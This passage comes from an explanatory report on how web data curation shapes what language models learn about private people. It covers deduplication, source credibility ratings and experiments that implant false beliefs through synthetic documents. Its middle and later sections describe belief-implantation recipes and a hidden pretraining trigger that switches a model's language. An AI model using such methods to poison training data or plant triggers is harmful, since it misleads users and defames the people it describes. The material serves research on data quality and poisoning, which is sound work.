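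Identifying the original publisher is the weakest step. The crawler may reach a copy before the original, and if the newspaper blocks the crawler, the earliest address in the archive will always belong to another site. The rule also does nothing about the false summary of Tarrowby's trial. The summary's wording is too different from the newspaper's to match it, so it forms its own cluster, and the rule treats the summary site as the original publisher. Unless that site corrects the story, all three rules keep the accusation.

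Keeping only the latest capture can also cause a date cut-off to discard older pages. In the Japanese corpus, fewer than 20% of pages collected around 2020 survived deduplication because newer copies replaced the rest. If a curator then applied a 2022 cut-off, a page written in 2015 and still online in 2024 would disappear, because only its 2024 copy would be left. The curator should apply the cut-off first, or give each surviving text the date of its earliest identical capture.

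Some corrections fall outside all these rules. A newspaper may print a correction as a short notice on a separate page, which won't match the original article and may be too short to pass the cleaning rules. A note added to the article itself may also be lost, because the final deduplication step in *Olmo 3* removes boilerplate that recurs across documents, and a newspaper's standard correction notice could look like boilerplate.

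Researchers could first test the keep rules without training a model. They could collect 400 articles about named people that newspapers later corrected, find captures from before and after each correction, and run the pages through a pipeline once for each rule. This would measure the share of corrections that survived to within about five percentage points. The test would also need to include true articles that someone later altered, because testing only corrected articles would make keeping the latest copy look better than it is.

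## Tests of source ratings: can a site's reputation stand in for the truth of its pages?

Deduplication does not remove the false summary of Joan Tarrowby's trial, but a curator could still drop the page based on a rating of the whole site that published it. In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) distinguish the credibility of a piece of content from that of the source that spreads it. A source rating uses the source's credibility to estimate that of everything it publishes. This saves a great deal of work because the web has millions of sites but billions of pages.

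### Lists, links and track records

A site's "reputation" can refer to different kinds of rating. Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia keep a list of "perennial sources", outlets whose reliability they have debated repeatedly, with labels such as "generally reliable" and "deprecated". Commercial raters use a fixed scheme. NewsGuard's journalists, for example, score news sites out of 100 on criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors.

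Link-based scores such as PageRank don't need human judges, but they mainly measure popularity. The Washington Post and The Guardian linked to BNN Breaking, the site that published the false story about Dave Fanning.

A track-record score depends on how many of a site's statements are true. The largest published attempt at one, *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015), rated 5.6 million websites without using links or editors' opinions.

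### How Knowledge-Based Trust worked

Google's software first used sixteen extraction programs to turn the text of web pages into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). These programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the system had to estimate jointly which statements were true, how accurate each site was, and where a program had misread a page.

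The reasoning is circular because a site is accurate if its statements are true, and a statement is probably true if accurate sites make it. The software handled this by giving every site a starting accuracy of 0.8, then repeatedly estimating which statements were true and using those estimates to update each site's accuracy, until the numbers stabilized.

Suppose all three pages about Tarrowby also name her employer. The newspaper and the club newsletter correctly name the coach company, but the machine-written summary names the swimming club. In the model, a site with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and otherwise picks one of *n* false answers at random. Each site therefore gives its answer a weight of *nA*/(1 − *A*). The software multiplies the weights of sites that agree and gives a weight of 1 to each possible answer that no site mentions.

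With *A* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, every site has a weight of 40. The coach company scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, the swimming club scores 40, and the nine unmentioned answers score 9 in total. The probability that Tarrowby works for the coach company is 1,600/1,649, or 97%.

The software then sets each site's accuracy to the average probability of its statements. If the summary site made ten statements and the other nine have an average probability of 0.66, its accuracy falls to about 0.6 and its weight to 15. Suppose the newspaper's accuracy rises to 0.95, giving it a weight of 190, and the newsletter's stays at 0.8. The table shows the result, along with two less favourable cases.

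| Sites that name an employer | Coach company (true) | Swimming club (false) |
|---|---|---|
| All three, at the starting accuracy | 97% | 2% |
| All three, after the update | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Newspaper and summary site only, after the update | 89% | 7% |
| Newspaper, summary site and two sites that copied the summary (accuracy 0.6 each) | 5% | 94% |

The third row shows the benefit of rating sites. If the two sites were equally accurate, their conflicting pages would tie, but the model favors the newspaper because of its better record. In the last row, the model treats two copies of the false summary as independent sources. Dong and colleagues knew of this weakness but left it unsolved because methods for detecting copying did not yet work on billions of pages. Machine paraphrasing probably makes this problem worse.

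The system handles misreadings by extractors similarly. For each extractor, it estimates *R*, the chance that the extractor picks up a statement that is on the page, and *Q*, the chance that it reports one that isn't. An extractor that reports a statement adds ln(*R*/*Q*) to the evidence that the page contains it, and one that doesn't adds ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)), which is normally negative. Suppose a poor extractor (*R* = 0.33, *Q* = 0.22) misreads the newspaper and reports that Tarrowby works for the swimming club, while a good one (*R* = 0.99, *Q* = 0.01) does not. The total is 0.4 − 4.6 = −4.2. If the newspaper was equally likely beforehand to have made the claim or not, the chance that it did is now only 1.5%, so its rating barely falls.

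### What the ratings found

The system processed 2.8 billion statements that extractors had collected from more than 2 billion pages by July 2014. To check the results, the researchers took 100 random sites with a score above 0.9 and examined ten statements from each. They judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because of extraction errors, off-topic statements or trivial ones, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films were in Hindi. No site failed for having too many false statements.

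Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. A curator who used links to judge accuracy would therefore have favoured some of the sites most likely to print rumours about people.

However, the system could rate only about a fifth of the 26 million sites in its data, because it required at least five correctly extracted statements from a site. About three quarters of pages yielded fewer than five. A swimming club with a few pages of results would probably have had no score.

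The method also relied on Freebase, a public database of facts that Google then ran. One measure of how well the system separated true statements from false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69 when the system started from Freebase's facts instead of a uniform value of 0.8. Freebase supplied many of the answers used for scoring, so this gain may overstate the improvement. The extractors matched names to entries in databases of this kind, so a bookkeeper without an entry would probably not have appeared in the data. The ratings came from statements about better-known people and things, and using them for Tarrowby assumes that a site is equally careful about everyone.

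### Why a quality classifier is no substitute

The quality classifiers in current pipelines can rate any page, however obscure its site. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain what the score means. If a document has probability *h* of appearing among the classifier's examples of good text (its reference texts) and *w* of appearing in the raw crawl, an ideal classifier gives it a score of

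*s* = *h*/(*h* + *w*).

A kind of text that is three times as common in the reference set as on the web scores 0.75. The formula has no term for truth. Two accounts of Tarrowby's trial that differ only in which person is the witness and which is the thief have nearly the same *h* and *w*, so they get nearly the same score.

When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text filtered more strictly with these classifiers, the models generally answered more school science questions correctly. But with most reference sets, the strictest filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference texts themselves. The researchers conclude that the classifiers help mainly by removing noise, and that they measure something close to similarity of style or subject.

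Better test results are also weaker evidence of truthfulness than they seem. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes an experiment in which researchers hid test questions in a large corpus and ranked every document with four classifiers. The classifiers that made training most efficient tended to rank the test questions highest, so some of the improvement in test results may come from selecting text that resembles the tests.

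The most direct comparison of quality scores with factual reliability comes from an older paper, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which took Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as its examples of good text. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets with poor ratings. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085). With samples this large, that *p*-value means that at any threshold, the shares of articles passing the filter from high-rated and low-rated outlets would have differed by no more than about two percentage points.

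The same filter gave lower scores to the kind of writing found on a small club's site. In a set of opinion pieces from American school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 percentage points, while doubling its length raised the score by 9. Rural schools scored lower than urban ones even after Gururangan and colleagues allowed for local house prices and education. These factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools, but the length and first-person wording of a short newsletter item that begins "We were thrilled" would still lower its score relative to a tidy machine-written summary.

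Newer classifiers learn from scores that a language model assigns for educational value, and those scores can be too generous. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 documents using the same instructions as the model, the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

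### Can language models judge sources?

A curator could instead ask a language model to rate sites, since its training data includes text about many of them. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. They labelled each document with a web address and gave the documents to models with instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

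| Share of cases in which the model failed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only relevant source is untrustworthy, and the model should decline to answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| A reliable source contradicts an unreliable one, and the model should follow the reliable one | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| The model should leave the unreliable source out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

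The ranges cover different pairings of sources. Models did worst when a bad source was the only one, as is usual for a private person with one page about them. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Still, every model could correctly identify the better sources when asked, so the failures did not come from ignorance. Gemini's reasoning sometimes flagged a piece of fan fiction as unreliable early on, but its final summary then used a detail from it.

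Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested finer distinctions among 132 real news sites. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that one of the sites had given a different number, and measured how far each model changed its answer. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

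That 0.03 probably understates how useful source ratings would be to a curator. It describes how models react to a claim while answering a question, whereas a curator would ask for ratings in advance and apply them with ordinary software. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate the sites, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with a composite of well-known human ratings. Ratings this accurate could separate an encyclopedia from a fan-fiction site, but they would put many news sites in the wrong order. The models' training data probably also contained a good deal about these sites, and it could not have contained that much about a club newsletter.

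### One rating for many kinds of claim

A site can be accurate in general but unreliable on one subject. Suppose a site makes 1,000 statements, 30 of them about court cases. Twelve of the statements about court cases are false, and so are eight of the others. The site is 98% accurate overall but only 60% accurate about court cases, which are the statements most likely to make someone lose a job.

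Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are limited because a site's reliability can vary by topic. For example, Drugs.com deserves more trust about medicines than about films. To reduce the problem, they used only news sites, which cover many topics. They say that reliability data for each combination of source and claim does not exist at scale, so their experiment did not measure how badly a site-wide rating fails.

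Some raters already give a source separate ratings for different subjects. Wikipedia's editors, for instance, rate Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other news. Dong and colleagues' method could in principle give a site one score for dates of birth and another for employers. But if a page had fewer than five statements of one type, the software pooled them with others from the same site, and fell back on a site-wide score if necessary. Small sites would therefore be the least likely to get separate scores.

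Models can limit their trust in a source by subject when they are shown its track record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used an invented village with two river forecasters, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models tested trusted the better forecaster's new river forecasts more. Five of them extended some of that trust to the forecaster's natural explanations of other events, such as a summer fever, but almost none to explanations involving spirits. The village log gave the models a complete record on one subject, which a curator seldom has for a real website.

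### Where ratings fail people

The pages about Tarrowby show how the three kinds of rating might work on obscure sites. The entries are likely outcomes, not measurements.

| Page | Editorial list | Link-based score | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's trial report | Unrated, unless the list covers small local papers | Middling | Good, if software can extract enough statements |
| Club newsletter | Unrated | Very low | Too few statements to rate |
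| Machine-written summary | Unrated until someone investigates | Low, unless large outlets link to the site | Possibly good |
| Neighbour's forum post | The rating of the whole forum | Often high, because the forum is popular | Probably poor |

A site of machine-rewritten news could earn a good track record because most of its statements come from accurate reports. In the American newspaper study described earlier, 41% of articles labelled as AI-generated had at least one hallucinated claim. If each of those articles had one false statement among 20, 98% of statements across all the labelled articles would be true. A rating based on individual statements would be high even though two in five articles contained an error.

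How a curator treats unrated sites matters more to private people than the ratings do. A curator who drops unrated sites loses the newsletter, which is the only record of Tarrowby's Channel swim, while one who keeps them probably keeps the false summary too. Personal blogs on a shared platform have a related problem, because a single rating for the platform's address covers thousands of unconnected writers.

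Highly rated outlets can also spread machine errors. Ars Technica published fabricated quotes from Scott Shambaugh, and a rating that admitted the site's other articles would have admitted that one too. The accurate account was on Shambaugh's personal blog. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 language models preferred information attributed to governments and newspapers over the same kind of information from individuals and social media users. That preference is often sensible, but a curator who used such a model to settle this dispute might well have kept the fabricated quotes and discarded Shambaugh's account.

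Ratings also go out of date when a site changes hands. The research centre's site may once have deserved a high score, but its old address now hosts generic blog posts. A curator should therefore date each rating and match it to pages captured around that time.

Source ratings probably cover few outlets outside English. The best-known Wikipedia list includes only outlets that editors of the English edition have argued about, so a regional paper in Kazakhstan may be missing because few of them have tried to cite it. A language model could rate some of the missing outlets, but it may know less about the places they cover. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' initial answers were far more accurate for countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, than for others. They did not test whether the models' ratings of news sites showed the same gap. If a curator treats missing outlets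 as untrustworthy, people covered only by those outlets will be the first to lose their accurate records.

People also disagree about who should compile the lists. Gururangan and colleagues cite survey evidence that readers are more likely to consider news factual if it matches their own politics, and raters could have the same bias. The practical disagreement may be smaller than the public arguments suggest, because earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues relied on found that different sets of ratings broadly agree about the news sites they have in common. But raters with similar assumptions could agree and still be wrong. A list's purpose matters too. Wikipedia's editors decide what an encyclopedia should cite, and they can reasonably reject a tabloid that has printed too many false stories, even though it may have published the only report of someone's acquittal.

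### Weighting pages instead of deleting them

Defenders of source ratings can reply that a curator could give pages from well-rated sites more weight instead of deleting anything. Suppose a page from a highly rated site has a weight of 4, a page from an unrated site 1, and a page from a poorly rated site 0.25. If the newspaper has a high rating and the summary site a poor one, the true account of Tarrowby's trial outweighs the false one by 16 to 1, and both remain in the corpus.

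Weighting works less well when a rumour has spread. In the earlier example, 21 versions of the theft story survived deduplication. Even if they all came from poorly rated sites, their combined weight would be 5.25, more than the newspaper's 4. Weighting also can't help if the newspaper blocks the crawler.

For a rare fact, weighting can also amount to deletion. Pipelines often apply a weight below 1 by keeping a random share of pages, so a weight of 0.25 removes about three pages in four. A fact that appears on 100 pages survives on about 25 of them, but a fact on a single page has a 75% chance of disappearing. A curator could instead keep every page and reduce its effect on training, but the model might then not retain a fact that appears on only one page.

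Another option is to keep the pages and attach their ratings as labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labeled retrieved documents as high, medium or low in credibility. On news questions where between half and three quarters of the documents were fake, a small Mistral model scored 0.20 without labels and 0.32 with them. A Mistral model fine-tuned to use such labels scored 0.61. For some other models, the labels alone helped little or lowered the score. The test was also easier than real use, because every fake article got a low label, whereas real ratings would mislabel some pages. Training experiments are needed to find out whether a model can learn to use such labels in pretraining.

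If a curator does use weights, unrated sites should probably get the same weight as average ones, and only sites with a documented record of errors should get low weights. That would protect the newsletter, but it would also leave the false summary at full weight until someone had checked enough of its publisher's other stories to show that the site often publishes errors about people.

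## Training experiments: what a model comes to believe from false documents

A curator can delete a false page, give it less weight or attach a warning, and the right choice depends on what a model would learn from the page. Researchers can test this by writing false documents, training a model on them and then questioning it. An implanted belief is a false claim that the model treats as true after this training. "Belief" here refers only to how the model behaves, whether or not it has a mind.

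### Implanting a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) ran an unusually detailed experiment of this kind, implanting 24 claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model that Meta had already fine-tuned for conversation. They sorted the claims into four classes by how hard they thought each would be to implant.

| Class | Claims | Example | What stands in its way |
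|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

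Johnson joined LIV Golf, a rival to the PGA Tour. In the false version, he refused $200 million out of loyalty to the PGA. The Syrian claim included a report that the rebel commander Abu Mohammed al-Golani had died, when in fact he went on to lead the country. Both men are famous, and none of the 24 claims is a criminal accusation against a private person.

The method had four steps:

1. The researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
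2. A language model listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then wrote and revised 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long. This cost roughly $80 per claim.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages. Both measures kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.
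4. They trained Llama on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in the model's instructions, and editing the parameters that seemed to store the original fact.

### Testing whether the claim took hold

Some tests measured whether the model used the false claim without being asked about it directly. In one case, the researchers trained a model on the claim that bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

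The researchers also tested the model under pressure. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

The trained models mostly kept to the false version, except on some egregious claims. In the debates they often defended it with details from the invented documents. Extra reasoning hardly helped. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which is built to reason before it answers, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The false beliefs also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the false documents were in English.

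The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events just before it. False statements about people tend to resemble these plausible claims about recent events, so an auditor probably couldn't rely on such a probe to find them.

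The scoring may make the beliefs look somewhat firmer than they were. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers discarded any it found ambiguous. On events after the cutoff, the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%, and the scores exclude these refusals. The original model also often favoured the false version of these events, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events.

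In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much larger gap between models' answers and their actions. They trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game where a fixed program turned the models' factual answers into a choice of card, the false choice became only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common. Slocum and colleagues used far more documents, in more varied forms, which may explain why the claims in those documents spread further into other tasks.

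Conversely, Tian and Rizoiu found that facts which passed the direct test still pushed decisions towards the false answer. They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Some models did not retain the posts' inflated number but still asserted that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording had this effect even when the training text kept the number at 24.

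A model could likewise fail to retain the £40,000 figure from the summary of Joan Tarrowby's trial and still associate her with a theft. An answer that omits the figure therefore does not show that the page had no effect on the model.

### Trained claims and prompted claims

Stating a claim in the prompt produced a much weaker belief than training on it. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models told to accept a claim used it in their tasks but often dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model on documents that matched facts stated in its instructions. The model then accepted new facts stated in a prompt more readily than before, but it still gave them up in longer arguments more easily than models trained on the claims themselves.

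This gives investigators a weak clue about the source of a false answer. If a chatbot calls Tarrowby a thief but retracts the claim at the first objection, it is somewhat more likely to have retrieved the claim than to have learned it firmly from thousands of documents. But it may retract a claim it learned from one or two pages just as easily.

The source named for a claim also seems to matter much more in a prompt than in training. *Whose Facts Win?* reports that models preferred credible sources in a prompt even when they had the option of not choosing.

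### What makes a false claim stick

Slocum and colleagues varied the false documents to find out which features mattered:

| Change to the documents | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|
| More of them, from 500 to 40,000 | Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000; egregious claims gained from more |
| Fewer different documents, repeated to the same total | Little loss for plausible claims, a clear loss for egregious ones |
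| Paraphrases of one text instead of varied documents | Similar direct answers, much less use of the claim in other tasks |
| Clearer statements and fewer inconsistencies | Stronger |
| More realistic documents | Little change |
| Respected real people and institutions, invented ones, or none | No difference |
| Everyday words instead of technical language | Somewhat weaker on some tests |

False claims tended to take hold better if the model found them more plausible before training. The researchers measured plausibility by giving the original model a choice between the true and false versions and recording the probability it assigned to the false one. The *r*² between this probability and how well the claim took hold was near 0.6 on most tests.

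The false claim that Tarrowby was a thief is probably among the easier ones to implant. A model with no information about her has little basis for rating "witness" as more likely than "thief", and reports of theft trials often mention thieves. An absurd claim, such as that she swam the Channel in twenty minutes, would probably take more repetition.

When the researchers asked the original Llama model to rate the documents, it rated those for most of the claims as highly synthetic, but it still learned from them. A model may therefore be able to recognise machine-written text when asked, yet not discount it during training.

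An older experiment suggests that a model learns to use a claim better from paraphrases than from identical copies. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and asked it to respond as each chatbot would. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it got at most 6% right, which the researchers attributed to noise around a 2% baseline. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, it got 17% right.

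Deduplication therefore misses the more harmful kind of repetition, such as the 20 machine paraphrases of the theft story earlier. But even a shallow belief can cause most of the harm to a private person, because an employer will only ask the chatbot who she is.

Berglund and colleagues also found that models often learn a statement in only one direction. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce his name when given the office and the year. Someone checking a model for the false claim about Tarrowby should therefore ask both who she is and who stole from the swimming club.

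### Warnings and fact-checks

One possible alternative to filtering is to keep false pages in the corpus and put a warning on each. Slocum and colleagues tested this by stating at the top of every false document that the text was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version of this notice listed the untrue statements.

Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The original model interpreted the notices correctly. When the researchers asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it cited the notice and identified the documents as false.

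Telling the model to pretend worked better. The researchers turned the false material into conversations and began each one by telling the model that the facts were false but that it had to act as if they were true. After this training, the model no longer treated the claims as true in ordinary use. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents, the format closest to a web page.

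These results are a reason to distrust warning labels, but they don't show that fact-checks are harmful. The rest of a labelled page still presents the false claim as fact. If the summary site put "this story is untrue" above its unchanged account of Tarrowby's trial, the page would closely resemble the documents in the experiment. A fact-check explaining that the treasurer stole the money and that Tarrowby gave evidence against him is different, because most of its sentences support the true account. Database entries that print a claim in full followed by the single word "false" are probably closer to the labelled documents.

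Training on a plain denial may also lead a model to associate a person with the thing denied. In a small side experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements that a made-up name is, or is not, a particular person. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model made more use of the "is" statements. When asked about the person's attributes, such as the country they had lived in, it used the "is" statements no more than the "is not" statements. A model that reads "Joan Tarrowby is not the thief" might similarly still associate her with theft.

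A curator should therefore probably keep fact-checks that give the true account, and drop false pages whose only correction is a label. Publishers can help by replacing the false sentence when they correct a story, since a notice above the old text may not undo its effect on a model. The experiments behind this advice used tens of thousands of documents about one claim, so the advice still needs to be tested on claims that appear on only a handful of pages.

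### How far this resembles pretraining

Half the documents in Slocum and colleagues' mixture were about a single claim. If 21 versions of the theft story were among the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication in *Olmo 3*, they would make up about one document in 460 million. Twenty-one is also only about 1% of 2,000, the number of documents at which beliefs started to appear.

Narrow training also has side effects that a few pages in a large corpus would be unlikely to cause. When trained without the marker and the ordinary web pages, the models sometimes mentioned the claim in largely unrelated answers. For example, a model trained on a claim about an ALS drug could bring up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Some models could also identify what they had recently been trained on.

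The order of training also differs. The false documents came last, after Meta had finished the model, so no later text could weaken the model's belief in the claim. In pretraining, billions of other pages may follow a false one.

However, text that makes up a small share of the corpus can still change how a model behaves. The *Gaperon* team, whose French and English models were described earlier, hid a harmless trigger in the pretraining data. In 25,600 English texts, three particular Latin words came just before a switch into French, and another 25,600 texts did the same for German. Each text appeared once among the 2 to 4 trillion tokens used for training. After training, the trigger words switched the language in 90% to 91% of tests with the smallest model and at least 98% with the two larger ones.

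Tens of thousands of documents can therefore have a lasting effect on a model even when other text vastly outnumbers them. A language switch is a fixed pattern that nothing else in the corpus contradicts, so it may be easier to learn than a claim about a person. The *Gaperon* team also inserted 130 entries of invented knowledge, which should provide a closer comparison, and left them for later research on misinformation.

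### How often a fact has to appear

Experiments on ordinary facts suggest that a single page can have some effect on what a model learns. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes adding invented facts to the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model, at three stages of pretraining. The first exposure to a fact raised its probability the most, and each later exposure had a roughly constant effect. These results are averages that leave out cases in which the fact became less probable after training, so they overstate the typical effect of an exposure.

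A model is more likely to recall a fact that appears on more pages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often a fact occurs in OLMo's corpus with how likely the model is to recall it. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and it appeared early in training. On such a line, going from one page to two raises the chance of recall as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the pattern holds for facts found on only one or two pages, removing one of two false pages about Tarrowby could matter more than removing hundreds about a celebrity.

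*LMEnt* (2025), which introduced a set of tools for tracing facts from training text into models, found that whether a model learned a fact depended on when the fact first appeared in training, as well as how often. Models learned the most facts in the last stretch of training, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was lowest then. A false page may therefore do more harm if it appears late in training.

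Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, found that repeating a fact too often in training data can reduce a model's recall of it. They trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on 58 billion tokens, after removing text that mentioned their test facts. They then inserted 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, between 10 and 10,000 times each, and tested recall with multiple-choice questions. Recall rose with repetition up to a point, then fell below that of models trained without the facts. Larger models reached the turning point after fewer repetitions.

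They describe recall *P* after *F* repetitions as

*P* = *aFᵇ* exp(−*cF*),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted numbers. The power term represents learning from repetition, and the exponential term represents the damage from too much of it. The slope is zero when *b* = *cF*, so recall peaks at *F* = *b*/*c*. If *b* were 0.2 and *c* were 0.0004, for example, the peak would come at 500 repetitions.

Repetition is unlikely to erase a widely copied rumour in this way. At the highest setting, Lv and colleagues inserted 281 million templated sentences. At a dozen tokens each, that is about 3.4 billion tokens, a noticeable part of the corpus. The collapse probably came from the quantity of repeated text, and one rumour about one person would never come close to that quantity.

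### When pages contradict each other

The experiments so far mostly used false documents that agreed with one another. A real corpus may contain both accounts of Tarrowby's trial, and what a model comes to believe then depends partly on whether the errors are consistent with one another.

Suppose ten pages correctly name a person's employer and ten others each name a different wrong one. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would give the correct employer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct answer would be by far the most likely, even though the model did nothing to favor true statements. If the ten wrong pages all copied the same mistake, the correct and wrong answers would each have a probability of 50%.

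In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour correct answers beyond this effect. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his program could have generated. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50% of the total probability of these solutions.

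When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When every error followed the same false rule, the 86-million-parameter model also had essentially no preference, giving the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% after adjusting for length. In further tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 5 points above neutral to 7 points below it when the model could learn which error to expect.

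These experiments used small models and artificial problems. One consistent false rule of a different kind did slightly worse than the correct answers, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The results still suggest that training filters out scattered mistakes better than consistent ones, and copies and paraphrases of a single false story are consistent mistakes.

Facts about people are also at a disadvantage because a model can't derive them from general rules. It can learn the rules of arithmetic from thousands of other problems, but it can't work out who stole from a swimming club that way. If the corpus contained the newspaper's report and 21 versions of the false summary, a model that matched those frequencies would call Tarrowby a witness in only one of 22 answers.

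### Learning whom to trust

A model could avoid this effect if it learned that some sources are more reliable than others. The finding that respected names made no difference suggests that models would not learn this, but two other experiments found that they can.

Berglund and colleagues invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots, for which the training data contained only the conflicting reports.

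| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Share of answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which outlet to follow, and followed it on chatbots for which it had no other evidence. When the outlets were equally reliable, its answers split roughly evenly. The test only required the model to recall the descriptions, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's version were inconclusive.

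Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect with less obvious labels. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless string. Separate statements defined the strings, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags, a reliable one used only for definitions that fitted the answers in the training data and an unreliable one used only for definitions that didn't.

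In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without questions showing which were right. The model later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 repetitions. It grew as the link between tag and accuracy became stronger, and disappeared when the tag was unrelated to accuracy.

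The researchers think part of the explanation is how training adjusts the model's parameters. Learning from a reliable definition moves them in a similar direction to learning to answer the related questions, while learning from an unreliable definition moves them in a different direction. The researchers measured this difference but could not establish what caused it.

These results are consistent with those of Slocum and colleagues because the training data differed. In both experiments on trust, other documents showed which source was right. The false documents about Roman concrete or Dustin Johnson provided no such evidence. They all supported the claim, whether they named a famous university or nobody, so the model had no conflict to resolve.

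The model may have learned in pretraining to trust famous institutions in general, and the experiment suggests that any such trust had little effect. But each model trained on 40,000 documents that all agreed, which may have been enough to implant the plausible claims regardless of their source. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect of credibility. A better test for web curation would give the model a few conflicting documents about each claim and vary which source was right.

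Learning to trust a source can also make a model more likely to accept that source's errors. In an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, when a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the good tag than on correct ones with the bad tag. A model that had learned to trust Ars Technica might similarly have absorbed the fabricated quotes that the site attributed to Scott Shambaugh.

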